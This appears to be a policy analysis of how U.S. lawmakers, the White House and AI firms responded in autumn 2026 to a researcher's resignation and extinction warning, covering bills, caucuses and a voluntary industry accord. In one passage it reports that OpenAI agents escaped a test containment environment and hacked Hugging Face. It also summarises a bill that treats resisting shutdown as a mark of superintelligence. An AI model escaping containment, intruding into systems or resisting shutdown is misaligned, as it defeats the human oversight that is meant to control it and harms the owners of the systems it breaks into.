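Luna is a better candidate. Her request for a special session put her at odds with Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House and her party's leader there. She wanted the session to consider AI and "what the future of the U.S. looks like", but didn't say what it should decide. She clearly thought the subject urgent, though that doesn't establish that she expects extinction.

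Cruz's change was mostly in tone. The bill he hoped to advance dealt with nuclear and biological threats that AI makes easier, not the danger Coxon described. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, had told Reuters about the bill in July, according to The Indian Express. Cruz also shared posts asking whether Coxon was coordinating with nonprofits that warn of catastrophe. He could fear AI and still distrust Coxon, but Coxon doesn't seem to have persuaded him.

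The most candid reaction came from a Democratic ranking member, the most senior member of the minority party on a committee, who would speak only anonymously. "I think he's wrong," the lawmaker said of Coxon in Solender (2026), *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, adding that people who make "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility. Someone who considers a claim very improbable does have grounds to trust the person making it a little less, but a true warning of something extreme would get the same reception.

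Even so, this ranking member supported creating a special House committee on AI, because it could "do that work for me". Advocates might gain a useful institution from someone who thinks they're wrong, but they would overstate their success if they counted the member as a convert.

Johnson rejected an emergency session, telling CNN on 13 September that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China". His argument is about the consequences of regulation, so proof that Coxon was sincere doesn't answer it. It assumes that whoever builds superintelligence first will be able to control it, which Coxon and Hubinger doubt. Coxon had also complained that people in the industry use exaggerated fears of China to justify moving faster. Van Hollen's proposal for talks was a more direct reply, since an agreement with China would weaken Johnson's reason to race.

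President Trump said on 10 September that he had no concerns about extinction. Four days later he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". His vice-president, JD Vance, was less dismissive, saying the next day that AI companies "building Frankenstein" should stop of their own accord, according to Hindustan Times. Vance put the responsibility on the companies and asked nothing of the government, though his remark may sound like agreement with Coxon.

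The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warnings as fear of data centres and of change. He had an unusual reason to discount what Anthropic's employees said, because his department was in a legal dispute with the company and was moving its classified work to other suppliers. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

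Critics who questioned the speakers' motives suspected different ones. Some thought Anthropic was promoting its product before the share sale. Taylor Budowich, who runs a group that supports Trump's AI agenda, called the demands for regulation "naked political activism". Wimbish and Dayen thought the companies wanted relief from their own spending. Any of these could be true of some of the speakers. None explains very well why Coxon left two months before his shares vested, unless he cared more about the politics than the money, in which case he was probably sincere.

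The post may have changed more minds than these statements show, because nobody questioned the same members of Congress privately before and after it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November, and that it already had more than two dozen members. The caucus plans to help write bills and investigate AI failures. Joining takes more commitment than posting on X. But Moran is one of its three chairs, and the caucus also promises to protect American leadership in AI, so a member needn't believe AI could cause human extinction to join.

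### Why Congress reacted in September

The lost shares probably had little effect on the first reactions. Mills reported the loss on the evening of 9 September, Washington time, after Cruz had appeared on a daytime talk show. Politicians already knew that Coxon had resigned, and giving up the job may have impressed them. The shares mattered more afterwards, when Coxon had to answer people who called the warning a stunt.

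The attack on Hugging Face in July explains more of what politicians proposed. During a test, OpenAI's agents escaped from the environment meant to contain them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hundreds of agents worked together. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked Altman about the attack in a letter on 9 September. Representative Suhas Subramanyam already wanted rules on containing AI systems because of it, as Kelley reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 24 August. The week before Coxon resigned, Lieu and another Democrat, Bill Foster, met Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, to discuss a special AI committee.

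All of this would probably have continued without Coxon. But the attack had been public for seven weeks, and neither it nor the summer's other incidents had caused a comparable reaction. The House was still in recess when he posted, so the members' return to Washington can't explain the difference.

Years of briefings had produced sympathetic members who could offer a plan as soon as reporters called. Advocates also helped to spread Coxon's message. He says that he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. Researchers at nonprofits quickly shared what he wrote, and his critics see a coordinated plot. Helping to publicise a resignation is not the same as arranging it, but the response was not entirely spontaneous.

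The briefings are a poor explanation for why so many members spoke. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, told the newspaper that this was "the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher". He was exaggerating, since researchers had testified to Congress for years. But if he was even roughly right about most members, the briefings had not reached them.

Politicians noticed Coxon because the public did. He ended his posts by asking other AI researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence without understanding its mind. Millions of other people read the appeal, so any member of Congress could assume that colleagues, journalists and constituents had seen it too. ControlAI had spent about a year building a list of a hundred British legislators so that each could see that others had signed. Coxon's post created similar common knowledge in about a day, although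 a signature commits a politician to more than a worried post does.

Elites heard this warning through a mass audience that Coxon had not built and could not have planned for. Advocates can't repeat that by asking more people to resign, because most resignations don't reach 110 million screens, as this one did. The public was also ready to listen because, as Axios notes, Americans were already souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres.

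The election gave members a reason to be seen reacting. The House had only four working days left before election day, so a member could demand urgent action with little risk of having to vote on any. Many Democrats spoke of AI as something to tackle in 2027 if they won. Representative Joe Morelle said Republicans "should be ashamed" of having done nothing. But Cruz wasn't on the ballot, and interest survived the election, which suggests that electoral motives weren't the only ones. The Democrats had just won large majorities, however, and may have thought the subject had helped.

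The most plausible account is that most of the proposals came from the Hugging Face attack and earlier advocacy, and that Coxon's post made it awkward to stay silent. The election then made Democrats more eager to speak than Republicans. His financial sacrifice probably contributed least to the reaction in Congress, although it is the best evidence of his sincerity.

### The accord and the bills

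On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its own models for dangerous abilities and tries to stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator then checks it again. A committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

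The accord is voluntary. It names no government auditor and sets no common testing method, so each company largely decides how strict its checks are. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Two weeks earlier Trump had said that AI needed no guardrail except himself, so even a voluntary accord was some movement. It also matched what opponents of regulation already wanted. Johnson had said that the companies should "self-police" and had suggested that Congress sit down with their executives. The accord constrains the companies slightly, because journalists can now ask them for the name of their auditor. A slowdown was the point of Amodei's essay, but the accord does not include one. On the same day Trump ordered officials to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial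 Intelligence" wherever the law allows.

By 14 September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Many of the important ones predated the resignation. The FRONTIER Act, for example, began as a proposal in June, and Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July.

Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were still negotiating their Senate bill. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that it might impose a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan,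 2026). The companies had long wanted relief from state laws, so they could gain from a bill that the September warnings had made more urgent.

The bill from Sanders and Greg Casar came after the resignation and went furthest. It would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress sets up a federal agency to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the abilities by which the bill defines superintelligence include speeding up AI research, getting into secure systems without permission and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. OpenAI's agents had arguably shown the second of these in July. Sanders was campaigning well before the resignation, so it may have affected the bill's timing more than its aim.

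The clearest sign that Coxon's warning may have influenced policy is in the new version of the FRONTIER Act. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, Trahan's rewrite would require companies to disclose recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, and to submit to audits of it. Coxon had warned about exactly this. Senator Maria Cantwell's autumn framework for AI policy also asks companies to report unsafe self-improvement. But AI companies were discussing the subject openly by then. Trahan's office also had not published the full text by the end of November, so outsiders could not compare it line by line with the July version.

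Obernolte had not accepted the changes. In late November he said House Republicans still hoped to pass the summer's bill before the new Congress met on 3 January, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti. The Democrats had reason to wait, since they would control the new House. The special committee on AI, which had seemed popular in September, was also in trouble. Some of the Democrats about to lead existing committees were lobbying against it to protect their own powers.

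On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what a final bill should contain. Congress had passed no law on the safety of advanced models. California had enacted the first state rules for independent auditors of AI, but the governor signed them on 9 September, the day after Coxon's post, too soon for the post to have caused them.

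Advocates were still hopeful. Nat Purser, whose institute wants compulsory audits, saw "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress because the public was paying more attention and states were passing their own laws. A new group called Irreplaceable had just begun a campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement and costing at least $1 million, to halt development of the most advanced AI.

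Meanwhile, Johnson and Jeffries supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. This was the AI measure with the most obvious backing from both parties' leaders. Its momentum came from a scandal at Nvidia and fear of China.
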